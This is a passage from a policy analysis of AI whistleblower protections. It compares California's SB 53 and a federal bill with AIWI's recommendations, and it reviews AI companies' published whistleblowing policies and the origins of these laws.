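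I think there is good reason to protect engineers as well as risk specialists, since an engineer may be the only person who notices that someone altered a test. There is a plausible case for a narrow definition that covers only risk specialists. They can better judge whether a test result is alarming, and fewer people could pass sensitive information to outsiders. But a report to the attorney general does not make the information public.

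The law gives risk staff a right that most American workers lack, and its rules on safety frameworks create new violations that everyone else can report under section 1102.5, so "illusion" is too strong a description. However, an employee who knows only that California has an AI whistleblower law could easily assume that it covers them.

### What AIWI wants in a whistleblower law

Ganz and Koch published their guide in July 2026 for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. They draw on standards from Transparency International and a US government office that advises on whistleblowing and add recommendations for AI companies. The same month, Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, used the guide to propose changes to the federal bill.

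| | Ganz and Koch's recommendation | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Any danger to public safety or health, however it arises | Substantial and specific dangers, if the company fails to respond appropriately |
| Violations | State and federal law | Federal law connected with AI |
| People | Also outside evaluators, board members, applicants, helpers and some relatives | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
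| Reports made as part of the job | Explicit protection | Not mentioned |
| Refusing an illegal order | Protected | Not mentioned |
| Internal reporting | Protected, with an anonymous channel | Protected, with no required channel |
| Proof | Report contributed to the punishment; employer must then justify it | Same |
| Punishment within 90 days | Presumed to be retaliation | No presumption |
| Back pay | Ideally doubled, and explicitly includes equity | Doubled, but equity not mentioned |
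| Penalties | Fines linked to revenue, and criminal liability for managers | None |
| Visas | Temporary right to stay | Not mentioned |
| Notice | Workplace posters or annual notices | Not required |
| Agencies | AI expertise and deadlines for replying | Not required |

The bill handles proof and internal reporting well, but leaves out some people who are likely to find problems. Outside evaluators often test a model before release without being paid by its developer. The bill would stop an evaluator's own employer from punishing them, but the developer could still cut off their access. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a developer gives access to under a written agreement.

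Equity could matter more to an AI employee than salary. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court left out equity, double back pay for a year without work would come to about $557,000, no more than the engineer would have earned by staying. Courts may well include equity, but a clear rule would make speaking up less risky.

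Employees on work visas may also have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. They also propose making it illegal for a company to impose a contract that discourages reporting, as Rule 21F-17 does for reports to the SEC. The current bill makes such a contract unenforceable against a whistleblower, which doesn't help someone who stays silent because they believe the contract is valid.

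The proposed 90-day presumption would help employees whose companies react quickly. It might not have helped Joshua DeFriez, because eight months passed between the researchers' first disclosure to Congress and Meta telling him he was losing his job. His later contacts with congressional staff might have restarted the 90-day period, if Meta knew about them.

Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $50 million for one act of retaliation, far more than it would normally pay a single employee. They also suggest up to a year in prison for managers who deliberately retaliate, and up to five in aggravated cases. These penalties could make the bill much harder to pass, and the simpler amendments on contracts and equity would probably help more employees.

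AIWI's two documents differ on whether the law should protect public disclosures. Ganz and Koch do not recommend this protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Gitau and colleagues also note the lack of precedent, but they recommend protection when official channels fail, would be futile, or would be too slow to prevent serious harm. The amendments also leave out the guide's recommendation that companies tell employees about their rights, although this would be cheap and would address the confusion over SB 53.

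### Publishing companies' internal policies

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 asking six AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and later to publish figures showing how well the policies work. Only OpenAI had published its policy, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*. More than 35 people and organisations joined the campaign. The Information reported that one company, which AIWI has not named, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

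| | Policy status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published in October 2024, revised in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Partly published in December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI | Unpublished or published only in fragments, December 2025 |

Anthropic's policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the officer in charge of the scaling policy, then Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Complaints about that officer go to the company's president. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run such a channel, independently of executives and company lawyers.

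Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy two weeks before SB 53 began requiring large developers to run an anonymous channel. AIWI praised the company for publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The law doesn't require developers to publish their policies, so AIWI's campaign may have made a difference, but Anthropic already had a legal reason to get its procedures in order.

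OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy on 12 January. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, other people or society, and applies to contractors as well as employees. A contractor in Kenya could therefore use it to report a danger that breaks no law, but could not necessarily sue if OpenAI broke the policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the earlier version for sending reports through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute. It is unclear whether the revision fixed this.

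When a company publishes its policy, employees and their lawyers can examine it before they use an internal channel. AIWI cites figures showing that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of people in retaliation cases that the SEC documented. The higher figure is a good reason to see a lawyer before reporting internally, though it does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous. Most whistleblowers start there, and a company is less likely to punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

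### Did the OpenAI disclosures lead to these laws?

In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Chris Coons's office justifies the federal bill by pointing to AI companies' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements. Grassley's office cites his 2024 letter to OpenAI as background. LawAI, a legal research group, traces the bill to the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, which it says helped persuade lawmakers that existing law had gaps. The National Whistleblower Center praised the Right to Warn signers when Grassley introduced the bill.

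But Grassley had been working on whistleblower law for decades and had helped write the whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley. The bill also covers the theft of AI technology, including by foreign entities, which has little to do with OpenAI's exit agreements. Representative Ted Lieu has proposed whistleblower protections in a separate AI bill. He said it drew on other members' bipartisan bills and a House task force's recommendations, according to CNBC's *AI bill would crack down deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*.

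California's law followed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, three months before Kokotajlo wrote publicly about OpenAI's agreement. The bill included whistleblower protections by the time Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then set up an expert group, whose 2025 draft report had a section on whistleblowers. LawAI urged the group to support protection for people who report public dangers even when a company hasn't broken its own policies.

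The OpenAI disclosures probably strengthened the case for California's SB 53, but the state was already trying to regulate advanced AI. The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, before the disclosures, and New York left whistleblower protections out of the final RAISE Act despite them. The disclosures had the most influence on the federal bill, which Congress has not passed.
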